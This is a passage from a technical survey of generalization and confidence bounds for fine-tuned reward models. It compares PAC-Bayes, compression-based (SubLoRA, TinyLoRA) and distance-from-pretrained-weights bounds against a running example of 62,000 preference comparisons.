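The good result at rank 32 applies only to the settings that training found, but a confidence set would contain every setting that fits the 500 examples equally well.

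### PAC-Bayes bounds for standard adapters

A PAC-Bayes bound takes account of which weights training actually reached. It starts from a prior P, a probability distribution over weights chosen before seeing the data. After training, it considers a distribution Q centred on the trained weights. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

expected loss ≤ training loss + √( (KL(Q‖P) + log(2√N/δ)) / (2N) ),

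where both losses are averages over weights drawn from Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures in nats how far Q has moved from P, and it takes the place of the capacity term. The result is a risk bound, not a confidence set.

*The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis by Guo (2026), reports such bounds for rank-16 adapters on three sizes of the language model Llama-2. The adapters were trained on Alpaca, a collection of about 52,000 instructions with responses. Guo divides the next-token log-loss by the loss of a uniform guess over the vocabulary, so a bound of 1 or more is vacuous.

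| Model | Training loss | Bound counting documents | Bound counting tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 0.847 | 1.148 | 0.918 |
| 13 billion | 0.791 | 1.117 | 0.873 |
| 70 billion | 0.724 | 1.071 | 0.822 |

The bounds fall below 1 only when every token counts as a separate sample. Comparisons cannot be counted this way, because the annotator gives one verdict per pair, even though a response may contain hundreds of tokens. A comparison therefore corresponds to a document, and all three bounds that treat each document as one sample are vacuous.

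The high training loss is part of the problem, so the size of the penalty is still worth checking. For the smallest model, the document bound exceeds the training loss by 0.30. With 52,000 documents, that would mean a divergence of at most about 9,400 nats for 8.4 million adapter weights, which is below the 12,000-nat limit of the running example.

The proof in the thesis cannot produce such a number. It uses normal distributions for P and Q and sets the variance of P to the average squared size of the trained weights, so the divergence is at least half a nat per weight, or 4.2 million nats. The penalty is then at least 6.3 for documents. For tokens, at the thesis's figure of about 128 per example, it is still at least 0.56, which brings the bound for the smallest model to 1.4. Widening P could reduce the divergence to 9,400 nats, but Q would then have to add noise about 20 times as large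 as the typical trained weight, which would drown out what the adapter had learned.

There are two further errors. The prior depends on the trained weights, which is not allowed, although correcting this would make little difference. In a worked example with rank 16 and 2,000 documents, Guo gives √(r(d_in + d_out)/N) as 0.18, but the stated values give 8.1. For the running example's rank-1 adapter and 62,000 comparisons, half a nat per weight gives a penalty of about 3.3, while the loss itself cannot exceed 1.

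The measurements closest to the comparison case come from *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026). The judges are language models that classify a response, or in one dataset a prompt, as safe or unsafe. Each example carries one label, and the bound treats the examples as independent, so the sample size means the same as it does for comparisons. After training, Lamb et al. round every adapter weight to 2 or 4 bits and compress the result into a file. Under a prior that favours short files, the divergence in nats is roughly the file's length in bits times log 2.

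Standard adapters of ranks 1, 2 and 4 gave vacuous bounds in every test, which covered five models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, four datasets and two measures of loss. On BeaverTails, the largest dataset, with 300,567 labelled responses, the adapter files took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits. Each label takes at most one bit to list, so even the shortest file was more than twice as long as a list of all the labels the adapter was trained to predict.

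The bounds for standard adapters were vacuous, although these adapters worked well. On BeaverTails, they made fewer test errors than the much smaller adapters for which Lamb and colleagues obtained useful bounds. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which studies training on tasks with automatically checkable answers, also says that standard adapters are too large for bounds of this kind.

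In the running example, the annotators' verdicts fit in 62,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on every matrix, rounded to 2 bits per weight, takes 5.2 million bits before compression.

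## Can the update be compressed until the count is small?

Describing a rank-1 adapter takes 5.2 million bits, 84 times as many as the full list of annotators' verdicts. A shorter description would directly reduce the slack, because the number of bits limits how many different updates can be described.

### Counting in bits

Suppose a fixed decoding program turns every string of b bits into a setting of the adapter, and so into a reward function. There are 2^b such strings, so the class has at most 2^b members. The slack for M candidates is log(M/δ), which gives

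ζ = b·log 2 + log(1/δ).

Each bit adds 0.69 nats to the log of the class size. The class is finite from the start, so this argument needs no covering number and avoids the accuracy ε and the Lipschitz constants, which contributed most of the slack for low-rank adapters.

Descriptions can also differ in length. Let C(r) be the length in bits of the description of r, in a code where no description is the beginning of another. By Kraft's inequality, the sum of 2^(−C(r)) over the class is then at most 1. Give each candidate r its own share of the failure probability, δ·2^(−C(r)). By Markov's inequality, the log-likelihood of r exceeds that of the true reward by more than C(r)·log 2 + log(1/δ) with at most that probability. The shares add up to at most δ, so a valid slack is

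ζ = C(r̂)·log 2 + log(1/δ),

where r̂ is the fitted reward. The other members of the class may have much longer descriptions without affecting the slack. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) uses the same weighted sum to obtain risk bounds for compressed image classifiers. The developer has to choose the code before seeing the comparisons, and r⋆ must still belong to the class.

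The constant-reward test can be restated as a comparison of file sizes. If a model gives an outcome probability p, that outcome can be recorded in log₂(1/p) bits, so N verdicts with an average log-loss of h take N·h/log 2 bits. Apart from about four bits for the confidence level, the set excludes the constant reward exactly when the description of r̂ and the verdicts encoded using it are together shorter than the plain list of N bits. In the running example, with a log-loss of 0.50, the encoded verdicts take 44,700 of the 62,000 bits. That leaves 17,300 bits, or about two kilobytes, for the update.

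A class this small also limits memorization. It has at most 2^17,300 members, and there are 2^62,000 possible lists of verdicts, so for nearly all lists no reward in the class reproduces every verdict. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found that rank-1 adapters on the Qwen2.5 models can store 2.0 to 2.5 bits of arbitrary data per trained weight. If the same holds for verdicts, an ordinary adapter needs only about 31,000 weights to memorize all 62,000.

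### A few hundred numbers in a random subspace

Evidence that fine-tuning needs few numbers dates from before low-rank adapters. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained a vector w of only d numbers and set all the weights of the model to

θ = θ₀ + P(w).

Here θ₀ is the vector of pretrained weights, and P is a fixed random projection from d dimensions to the full number of weights. A random seed reproduces P, so anyone who has the pretrained model can reconstruct the fine-tuned one from w and the seed. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest d that reaches 90 per cent of the score of full fine-tuning.

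RoBERTa-Large had an intrinsic dimension of 207 on MRPC, a set of about 3,700 sentence pairs labeled as paraphrases or not, and 774 on QQP, which has 363,000 question pairs with the same kind of label. The smaller BERT-Base had intrinsic dimensions of 1,608 on MRPC and 8,030 on QQP. Larger models generally had lower intrinsic dimensions, and the dimension also fell as pretraining went on. Both tasks are supervised and have two outcomes, like fitting a reward model.

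Aghajanyan and colleagues also bound the gap between training error and expected error at order √(d/m) for m examples. This omits the bits needed to store each of the d numbers. With 16 bits per number and explicit constants, the bound is 0.11 for QQP but a vacuous 0.56 for MRPC.

The 90 per cent criterion is also lenient. If a fully fine-tuned reward model is right on 80 per cent of pairs, a compressed one qualifies with 72 per cent, although it has lost more than a quarter of the full model's improvement over guessing. If the compressed model is equally confident on every pair, its log-loss is 0.59, and the limit in the running example falls from 12,000 to 6,200 nats. At 16 bits each, 774 numbers take 8,600 nats, which exceeds the limit. At 8 bits each they take 4,300, which is acceptable if the rounding does little harm.

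Later work combined random subspaces with rounding and data compression. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) reduced a classifier of handwritten digits to 0.38 kilobytes. For language models, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, introduced SubLoRA, which generates the entries of the low-rank factors from a shorter vector:

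θ = θ₀ + LoRA(Pw).

They round w to 11 or 17 levels near the end of training and then apply arithmetic coding, which uses fewer bits for common levels. In their main experiments, they train GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, from random starting weights. The bound on its loss is 12.12 bits per token, while a uniform guess has a loss of 15.62. Compression makes the model much worse. Its measured loss on new text is 10.53 bits per token, compared with 4.35 for ordinary training, and it often writes ungrammatical text.

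In an appendix, Lotfi and colleagues describe an experiment closer to a reward model. They fine-tuned a pretrained GPT-2 with SubLoRA on QQP and on CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. With 30,000 trained numbers, they obtained upper bounds on the error of 35.3 per cent for QQP and 38.9 per cent for CoLA. When they started from random weights instead, the bounds were 71.7 and 53.4 per cent, both vacuous.

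The paper compares these results with a guessing error of 50 per cent, which makes them look better than they are. About 63 per cent of QQP pairs are not duplicates and about 70 per cent of CoLA sentences are acceptable, so always giving the more common answer has an error of about 37 per cent on QQP and 30 per cent on CoLA. The QQP bound is only slightly better than this baseline, and the CoLA bound is worse. For comparisons between two responses, 50 per cent is the right baseline, since a developer can put the responses in random order.

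The CoLA result shows how short a code can become. The training set has about 8,500 sentences, so an error bound of 38.9 per cent requires a code of at most about 3,700 bits, or an eighth of a bit per trained number. Nearly all the numbers must have been rounded to the same level.

### Thirteen parameters

An ordinary rank-1 adapter needs d_in + d_out numbers for every matrix, so its size grows with the width of the model. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, remove this dependence with a method they call TinyLoRA. It changes a frozen matrix W to

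W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V come from the singular value decomposition of W, cut off at rank r, so they add nothing to the description of the update. Each P_i is a fixed random r × r matrix. Training adjusts only the u numbers v₁ to v_u, and several weight matrices can share them. If all the weight matrices share a single number, the whole update has one parameter.

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about 7.6 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems. Training just 13 numbers by reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 76 to 91 per cent, and training 120 raised it to 95 per cent. The 13 numbers take 208 bits, or 144 nats. A reward model described this briefly would need to beat a coin toss by only 0.0024 nats per comparison for the confidence set to exclude a constant reward.

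The improvement on GSM8K may be smaller than it looks, because another table in the paper lists the untrained model at 88.2 per cent, a baseline taken from earlier work. That would leave a gain of about 4 points. Training 196 numbers also raised average accuracy across GSM8K and five harder benchmarks from 40.3 to 53.2 per cent, while full fine-tuning reached 55.2.

Supervised training on written solutions did much worse at these sizes, with 83 per cent at 13 numbers and 84 per cent at 120. Tiny updates helped large models far more than small ones, and Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance. All the tasks were mathematical. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have the required knowledge, so that training only has to change its style, for example towards longer answers.

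Although reward models are trained by supervised likelihood, this result may not count against them, because the explanation that Morris and colleagues propose is about the amount of information in the training signal. Supervised training on a solution rewards the model for predicting every word, including details that have nothing to do with being correct. In reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, each attempt supplies at most one useful bit. Fitting a reward model is similar in this respect. Each comparison supplies at most one bit, since the Bradley-Terry likelihood scores only the verdict and does not require the model to reproduce either response.

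Another part of their explanation does not carry over to reward models. Reinforcement learning generates new responses at every stage, so chance associations between features and high reward tend to average out. A reward model is trained on the same comparisons repeatedly, so chance associations in those data persist. It may also have to learn judgements that the base model cannot yet make.

The results on QQP suggest that supervised training on yes-or-no labels can succeed with an update of only hundreds of numbers. The useful bounds that Lamb, Torr and Rudner obtained for safety judges, using adapters much smaller than standard ones, suggest the same. Neither result concerns human preferences between responses, which may be harder to predict with a small update.

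### Bounds for verifiable rewards

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* applies TinyLoRA to tasks where a program can check the answer. Its main theorem gives a lower limit on a model's expected accuracy on new prompts:

expected accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) · √( (C·log 2 + 2·log C + log(2/δ)) / (2m) ).

Here m is the number of training prompts, n is the number of sampled responses per prompt, and C is the length of the update's code in bits. The 2·log C term accounts for marking where the code ends.

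The proof is complicated by random responses, whose distribution changes with the update. The paper handles this with the Gumbel-max trick, which uses the fact that sampling a word is equivalent to adding Gumbel noise to every word's score and choosing the word with the highest total. If the noise is drawn beforehand, the response is a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the update. Hoeffding's inequality then bounds the error for each possible update, and a weighted union bound extends this to all updates at once.

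The training procedure has three stages.

1. Reinforcement learning trains a teacher, a rank-64 adapter on Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters.
2. A student with a TinyLoRA update learns from the teacher by on-policy distillation. The student writes responses, and training moves its probabilities for each word towards the teacher's. The update has 16 numbers for each of 249 matrices, or 3,984 in all.
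3. Rounding maps each number to one of five levels, and an arithmetic code stores the result.

The theorem does not restrict how training finds the update, so the bound counts only the student's code, not the size of the teacher. Distillation matters in practice, because training the TinyLoRA update directly by reinforcement learning instead lowered the bounds by 15 per cent on average.

The paper reports results in four domains.

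| Domain | Training prompts | Code length (bits) | Code length (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 5,400 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 2,400 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 2,600 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 5,500 |

At 95 per cent confidence, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points above the base model's measured accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the student's. The students kept 84 to 97 per cent of their teachers' accuracy. On database queries, the base model was right only about 5 per cent of the time. That task requires a strict output format, so much of the improvement there may come from learning the format.

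Standard rank-1 adapters on the same model gave vacuous bounds at every level of rounding. Rank-1 adapters on a model with 2 billion parameters gave bounds below the accuracy of the untrained model.

Each reported figure bounds the risk of one trained student, and a held-out test would give a tighter bound without any compression. But the theorem holds for every update in the class at once, and the same count of updates can set the slack of a confidence set.

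### The code lengths in the running example

With 62,000 comparisons, codes of these lengths would give slacks of about 2,400 to 5,600 nats, including the confidence level and the marking of the code's end, all below the limit of 12,000 nats. A simple code that uses three bits for each of the 3,984 numbers also passes, at 12,036 bits in total, or 8,300 nats. The linear head passed earlier only with the trained features frozen, but a TinyLoRA update changes every layer.

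The corresponding risk bound would be weak, because 62,000 is far below the number of prompts in any of the four domains. The penalty would be 14 to 21 percentage points, so a reward model with 80 per cent accuracy on its training comparisons would have a guaranteed accuracy of 59 to 66 per cent.

A reward model also needs a way to output a number. If the developer adds a linear head with 4,096 weights and rounds them to five levels, the head alone takes 6,600 nats. The TinyLoRA update for the running example, with 16 numbers for each of 224 matrices, takes 5,800 nats at five levels. Together they exceed the limit. Aghajanyan and colleagues avoided this problem by generating the head from the same short vector as the rest of the update. The developer could instead use the model's own score for a fixed word, such as "good", as the reward.

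The limit of 12,000 nats assumes a log-loss of 0.50, and a compressed model will probably fit less well. If compression reduces the reward model's accuracy by as much as it did for the weakest student, from 80 to 67 per cent, and the model is equally confident on every pair, the log-loss rises to 0.63 and the limit falls to 3,700 nats. Only the two shorter of the four codes in the table still pass.

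Accuracies in this range are realistic even without compression. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.2-3B with a penalty that favours sparse solutions, and measured accuracies of 69.4 and 67.3 per cent on two preference datasets. On 62,000 comparisons, these accuracies would give limits of about 4,800 and 3,800 nats. The true limits could be higher, since a well-calibrated model whose confidence varies between pairs has a lower log-loss than an equally accurate one with the same confidence on every pair.

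### How many bits does a fine-tuned model need?

The code lengths for verifiable rewards may not carry over to another dataset or base model. In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) measured how far they could compress a trained adapter. Their behavioral rate is the smallest file size, in bits per adapter weight, that preserves 90 per cent of fine-tuning's reduction in held-out loss.

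The number of bits depends on both the dataset and the base model. Training on the same mathematical data needed 0.41 bits per weight on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.03 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a closely related model. Among three datasets, the one for tagging financial reports needed the fewest bits on six of seven base models, but the mathematical data needed fewer on Qwen2.5-7B.

This number is hard to predict before training. David and colleagues computed a statistic from the gradients of the loss on the training examples, and it ranked the datasets well on one base model (rank correlation 0.92). But on three further sets of measurements, similar statistics that they had chosen in advance gave correlations of −0.4, −0.1 and 0.1. More varied training data also increased the rate with computation fixed, so a developer who collects more comparisons to raise the limit for a reward model may find that the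 update needs a longer code as well.

The size of the rounding error in the weights was a poor guide to how much of the improvement compression kept. At about one bit per weight, one method had a relative error of 0.54 and kept only 3 per cent of the improvement, while another had a relative error of 0.56 and kept 86 per cent. Covering arguments for adapters rely on distances between weights, so their bounds can include many nats for differences that hardly affect the model's output.

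These adapters had rank 16, and David and colleagues compressed them only after training. At 0.41 bits per weight, the 42 million weights of the running example's rank-16 adapter take 17 million bits, a thousand times the limit of 17,300. The TinyLoRA codes are much shorter because TinyLoRA restricts the update during training. A behavioral rate also depends on the compression method, so a better method could give a lower one.

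### Reward models

No one appears to have computed a code-length bound for a reward model trained on human comparisons. One of the datasets in the behavioral-rate study, hh-rlhf, is a collection of such comparisons, but David and colleagues used it as text for fine-tuning language models and did not fit rewards to it.

Several papers prove general risk bounds for reward models. *Reward Model Generalization for Compute-Aware Test-Time Reasoning* (2025) states the standard PAC-Bayes bound for distributions over a reward model's parameters. *VRM* (2026) bounds the share of pairs that a reward model puts in the wrong order, using a distribution over latent variables that the model infers from each prompt and response. *LEASE* (2024), which trains partly on labels that the reward model supplies, uses Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of functions can fit random labels. Getting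 a guarantee for a particular reward model from any of these theorems requires calculating the theorem's complexity term. For standard adapters, that term has been too large wherever researchers have calculated it with one label per example.

The missing experiment would be small. A developer could train an ordinary reward model on the comparisons, use it to score many additional responses, and fit a TinyLoRA student to both the scores and the original verdicts. Each score would give the student more information than a verdict does, and using more scores would not lengthen the student's code. The constant-reward test would then need only the student's compressed file size and its log-loss on the 62,000 comparisons.

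## What do bounds based on distance from the pretrained weights deliver?

Compression keeps an update small by restricting its form. A developer can instead train every weight and restrict only how far the weights move from their pretrained values. Fine-tuning tends to move them only a little anyway. In *Improved Regularization and Robustness for Fine-tuning in Neural Networks*, Li and Zhang (2021) fine-tuned the image classifier ResNet-18 on seven datasets and found that each layer moved a small distance relative to the size of its pretrained weights. The later layers moved furthest.

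Let w₀ be the pretrained weights, w the fine-tuned weights and D the largest permitted distance between them. Then w lies in a ball of radius D around w₀. A ball in 8 billion dimensions contains a vast number of distinguishable weight settings, but most of them may behave almost identically on the data.

### Counting the functions in a ball

A linear reward shows why the bound need not depend on the number of weights. Let z_i be the feature difference for comparison i, and let Z be the length of the longest z_i. Moving the weights by a vector v of length at most D changes the reward difference on comparison i by v·z_i, which is at most A = DZ in absolute value. The following procedure describes v well enough to give all N changes to within ε.

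1. Start with the guess u = 0.
2. Find a comparison on which u·z_i differs from v·z_i by more than ε. If there is none, stop.
3. Add εz_i/Z² to u if u·z_i is too low, or subtract it if u·z_i is too high. Then return to step 2.

Each correction reduces the squared distance between u and v by at least ε²/Z². The squared distance is at most D² to begin with, so the procedure stops after at most (A/ε)² corrections. Each correction picks one of N comparisons and one of two signs, so

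log 𝒩(ε) ≤ (A/ε)² · log(2N + 1).

The number of weights does not appear in the bound, so the bound is the same for 8 billion weights as for 4,096 if A is the same. The drawback is that the bound contains a factor of 1/ε², while counting weights gives a term that grows only with log(1/ε). Counting weights is therefore the better method when ε is very small.

### Products of layer norms

If layer j of a deep network has a weight matrix with norm B_j, it can stretch its input by a factor of up to B_j. Moving that layer's weights a distance D_j can therefore change the network's output by up to D_j times the product of the other layers' norms, which equals (D_j/B_j) times the product of all the norms.

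Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil (2020), in *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning*, prove a risk bound of this form for feed-forward networks. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the class satisfies

expected loss ≤ training loss + 4·√(log 2d)·c·ρ·C · (Σ D_j/B_j) · (∏ 2B_j) / √N + 3·√(log(2/δ)/(2N)).

The factors are as follows:

- N is the number of training examples, each input has d entries, and C is the largest absolute value of any entry.
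- c is the number of classes, and ρ limits how fast the loss, which lies between 0 and 1, can change with the output.
- D_j is the greatest distance that layer j may move.
- B_j is an upper limit on the norm of layer j, both before and after fine-tuning.

The norm here is the maximum absolute row sum, which is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of the matrix. The theorem also requires the pretrained weights to be independent of the fine-tuning data.

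Suppose a network has five layers, and each row of its weight matrices has 1,000 entries with an average absolute value of 0.01. Each B_j is then about 10. If fine-tuning moves every layer by 1 per cent of its norm, the sum of the relative distances is 0.05, but the product of the 2B_j is 20⁵, or 3.2 million. With d = 1,000, c = 2, ρ = C = 1 and 62,000 examples, the middle term is about 14,000, even though the loss cannot exceed 1.

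Halving the distances halves this term, but adding a sixth layer of the same kind multiplies it by 24. The term falls below 1 only if each layer moves by no more than about 0.00007 per cent of its norm. Even if every norm is 1, the factor of 2 per layer contributes 2³², or about 4 billion, in a network with 32 layers.

An earlier bound by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) uses covering numbers and measures the weights' distance from fixed reference matrices, which can be the pretrained weights. Lei and Xie (2026) point out in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* that the norm in this bound makes the bound depend heavily on the network's width.

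The bounds have been more useful as a guide to training. Gouk and colleagues limit the distance directly. After each training step, they replace the weight matrix W of a layer by

W₀ + (W − W₀) / max(1, ‖W − W₀‖/γ),

which pulls the matrix back to distance γ if it has moved further than that. In their experiments this worked better than adding a penalty for distance to the loss. For a confidence set, a hard limit has the further advantage that it defines a class of functions, whereas a penalty does not guarantee any particular radius. Li and Zhang let the limit grow from layer to layer, since the later layers move further. Combined with a method for correcting wrong labels, this improved on earlier fine-tuning methods by 1.76 per cent on average over the seven image datasets.

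### A Gaussian prior at the pretrained weights

In PAC-Bayes bounds, distance can enter through the divergence KL(Q‖P) between the prior P and a distribution Q around the trained weights. P can be a normal distribution centred at the pretrained weights w₀, and Q a normal distribution centred at the trained weights w, both with variance σ² for every weight. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) uses this pair for fine-tuned models that combine images and text.

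To find the divergence, draw weights w + u from Q, where u is the noise. The logarithm of the ratio between the two densities at this point is

(‖w − w₀ + u‖² − ‖u‖²) / (2σ²) = (‖w − w₀‖² + 2u·(w − w₀)) / (2σ²).

The noise has mean zero, so the last term averages to zero, and

KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖² / (2σ²).

The number of weights cancels only because both distributions have the same variance. When the variances differ, the formula in *FragileFlow* (2026) adds (d/2)·(s − 1 − log s) nats, where d is now the number of trained weights and s is the ratio of the variances. For a rank-16 adapter with 42 million weights, a ratio of 1.1 adds about 98,000 nats.

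A larger σ reduces the divergence, but the bound then applies to a model with more noise in its weights. Li and Zhang measured how this noise affected the training loss of fine-tuned ResNet-18 models.

| Noise σ | Loss on bird species (CUB-200-2011) | Loss on indoor scenes (MIT-Indoor) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| 0.001 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| 0.01 | 1.45 | 1.11 |

These models tolerate noise with σ = 0.001 but not σ = 0.01. Models trained from random weights had higher losses at every noise level, and their losses rose more at σ = 0.01.

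With 62,000 examples, a penalty of at most 0.1 requires a divergence of about 1,230 nats or less. This limits the length of the whole update to at most 50σ, which is 0.05 when σ = 0.001. An update of length 1 would have a divergence of 500,000 nats and a penalty of 2, which is more than the maximum possible loss of 1.

In the running example, the noise on 8 billion weights has a total length of about 89,000σ. For the penalty to stay below 0.1, the model must therefore tolerate noise about 1,800 times as long as the update. This is possible because the noise is spread over billions of directions, and the loss may be insensitive to most of them. But the bound is useful only if the model does tolerate that much noise.

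Li and Zhang also prove a theorem that needs no measurement of the noise. They allow the noise to raise the loss by at most ε and use the layer norms to work out how large σ can be. In their bound, the divergence is at most of order

(H/ε²) · (Σ_i ∏_{j≠i} (B_j + D_j))² · Σ D_i²,

apart from a logarithm and the size of the inputs. H is the largest width, and B_j now limits the spectral norm of a pretrained layer, the most by which it can stretch any input. The product of layer norms has returned, because a worst-case analysis assumes that every layer amplifies the noise as much as its norm permits.

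### Weighting the distance by curvature

Ju, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Deep Neural Networks with Hessian-based Generalization Guarantees*, measure the sensitivity to noise with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Let v_i be the change in the weights of layer i, written as one long vector, and H_i⁺ the Hessian for that layer with its negative eigenvalues set to zero. If the loss never exceeds C, their bound on the gap between expected and training loss is roughly

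√C · Σ_i √( max v_iᵀ H_i⁺ v_i / N ) + ξ,

where the maximum is over all possible examples and ξ is an error term of order N^(−3/4). A long move in a direction where the loss is flat costs little, while a short move in a steeply curved direction can cost a lot.

The Hessian predicted the effect of noise well. On a ResNet-18 fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, a dataset of images in 100 classes, noise with σ = 0.01 raised the loss by 0.86, compared with a predicted 1.07. At σ = 0.02 the loss rose by 4.43, compared with a predicted 4.27.

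Ju and colleagues then compared their measure with the gap between test and training loss for different fine-tuning methods. In scatter plots, models with larger values of the measure had larger gaps. They used ResNet-50 on two image datasets and BERT-Base on the paraphrase dataset MRPC. The main text mentions seven methods, but the appendix lists six for the image models: early stopping, weight decay, label smoothing, mixing pairs of examples, a penalty on distance and a hard limit on distance. The seventh is presumably fine-tuning without early stopping. The appendix lists four methods for BERT-Base.

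They also compared their Hessian-based bound with six earlier ones. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the bound of Gouk and colleagues was 2 × 10⁶⁹ and that of Li and Zhang was 1.6 × 10²⁷. The smallest of the six was 1.6 million. The Hessian-based bound was far smaller, at 2.26, but still close to useless, since a uniform guess over ten classes has a log-loss of 2.30. On the two text tasks, which have two classes each, its values were 3.83 and 9.71, both above the log-loss of 0.69 for a uniform guess.

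Even these figures are not valid guarantees. Ju and colleagues computed the maximum over both the training and test data, so the bound uses the test set. The theorem also assumes smooth activation functions, which ResNet-50 does not have. The constant in ξ contains the cube of the product of all layer norms and widths, so the reported totals cannot include the full error term.

A more serious problem is that the proof's prior depends on the training data, when a PAC-Bayes prior must be independent of it. The proof gives the prior and Q the same noise covariance, and chooses that covariance using v_i, the direction in which training moved the weights.

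A prior with equal noise in every direction avoids this problem. It replaces v_iᵀH_i⁺v_i with Tr(H_i⁺)·‖v_i‖², where the trace Tr sums the curvature over all directions. The paper gives this version for fine-tuning with a limit on distance. If the update is unrelated to the curvature, the correction multiplies a layer's term by the square root of the layer's number of weights. This factor is 768 for a 768 × 768 matrix in BERT-Base. It is smaller if training moves the weights mainly in steeply curved directions.

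The correlation is still useful evidence that curvature matters. A developer could use the measure to compare fine-tuning methods, but not to certify a particular model.

### Recent bounds for transformers

No distance-based bound from 2025 or 2026 appears to be non-vacuous for a fine-tuned language model of realistic size. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) observes that PAC-Bayes bounds on the weights of large language models are often vacuous, and derives bounds for the choice of prompt instead.

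*LENSLLM* (2025), a paper on selecting models to fine-tune, extends the Hessian-based bound to transformers. It keeps the term v_iᵀH_i⁺v_i and a limit on how far each layer may move, so the larger weakness of the original proof would have to be fixed here too before the bound could certify a model.

*Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* (2026) comes closest to reward models, since it adapts language models to the preferences of individual users. It uses two normal distributions with equal variance to design a penalty on the distance from a shared starting point. The deployed model uses the mean weights without noise, and the paper states that its theory does not bound the risk of that model.

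*Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (Sakai and Imaizumi, 2026) gives a bound that depends less on depth than earlier norm-based bounds for transformers, which contain a factor C^L, where L is the number of layers and C the amplification per layer. For each weight matrix, the analyst can choose after training whether to measure its rank or its norm. The bound uses the weights themselves, not their distance from the pretrained values.

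They computed the leading factor of the bound for a family of small BERT models, and the best choice was to use rank for every matrix, so something close to a parameter count did better than a norm. They say the bounds are probably vacuous in absolute terms. With all constants set to 1, a width of 4,096, 32 layers, 62,000 examples and 1,000 tokens per example, the version that limits only the spectral norms gives about 390.

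Non-vacuous bounds exist for very small networks. For networks with one hidden layer, Lei and Xie multiply the distance each hidden unit moves by the size of its outgoing weights and add up the results, so a unit with little influence on the output contributes little. The resulting bound depends on the width only through a logarithm, and in their experiments it was below 1 for networks with more weights than training examples.

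Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, study a transformer with two attention layers that learns functions of binary inputs. Their bound combines a normal prior centred at zero with the trace of the Hessian. For a sum of ten parity functions of two bits each, on 20-bit inputs, the bound is non-vacuous with 8,192 examples. This result relies on measuring part of the noise sensitivity on a hand-built network. If a formula replaces the measurement, the bound needs about 2 billion examples, although there are only about a million possible inputs.

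The theorem also assumes that the trained network has smaller weights and lower curvature than the hand-built one. In the paper's experiments, both were roughly 100 times smaller.

Lamb and colleagues obtained non-vacuous bounds for safety judges by using adapters that take few bits to describe, rather than by keeping the weights close to their pretrained values. Their most compact adapter for Llama-Guard-3-8B has one trained number per layer, rounded to 2 bits, and a single 16-bit scale shared by all 32 layers. Describing it takes 80 bits, or 55 nats. Under a normal prior with standard deviation σ, an update of length 10.5σ would also take 55 nats.

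### The slack for a ball

A bound on the number of functions in a ball also gives a slack for a confidence set. An error of ε in a reward difference changes the log-probability of a verdict by at most ε, so a valid slack is

ζ = (A/ε)² · log(2N + 1) + Nε + log(1/δ).

For the linear head in the running example, which starts from zero, A = 20. At Zhan and colleagues' accuracy of ε = 1/N, the slack is 18 trillion nats. The best choice, ε ≈ 0.53, reduces the slack to about 50,000 nats. This is still worse than the 30,000 nats from counting weights, and it grows as (AN)^(2/3), apart from a logarithm.

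Using a single accuracy is wasteful. A standard technique called chaining combines coarse and fine approximations and reduces the slack to order A√N, again up to logarithms. The normal prior gives the same rate with explicit constants, in three steps:

1. The Markov argument for a single wrong candidate also works for the likelihood averaged over the prior P. With probability at least 1 − δ, its logarithm exceeds the true reward's log-likelihood by at most log(1/δ).
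2. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of the likelihood averaged over P is at least the mean log-likelihood under Q minus KL(Q‖P), for any distribution Q.
3. Centre Q at the fitted weights ŵ, with the same variance as P. The true reward's log-likelihood is then below that of ŵ by at most

ζ = N · (rise in average log-loss caused by the noise) + ‖ŵ − w₀‖²/(2σ²) + log(1/δ).

The developer has to fix w₀ and σ before seeing the verdicts. For a linear reward, the slope of the logistic curve is at most 1/4, so the noise raises the average log-loss by at most σ²Z²/8. Choosing σ to minimize the total gives

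ζ = A√N/2 + log(1/δ).

For the linear head, the new slack is about 2,500 nats, well below the limit of 12,000. The large-sample approximation gave a similar 2,300 nats, but the new slack holds for any number of comparisons and any features of bounded length. Knowing that the weight vector is short therefore gives about as small a slack for the linear head as the classical half-nat rule.

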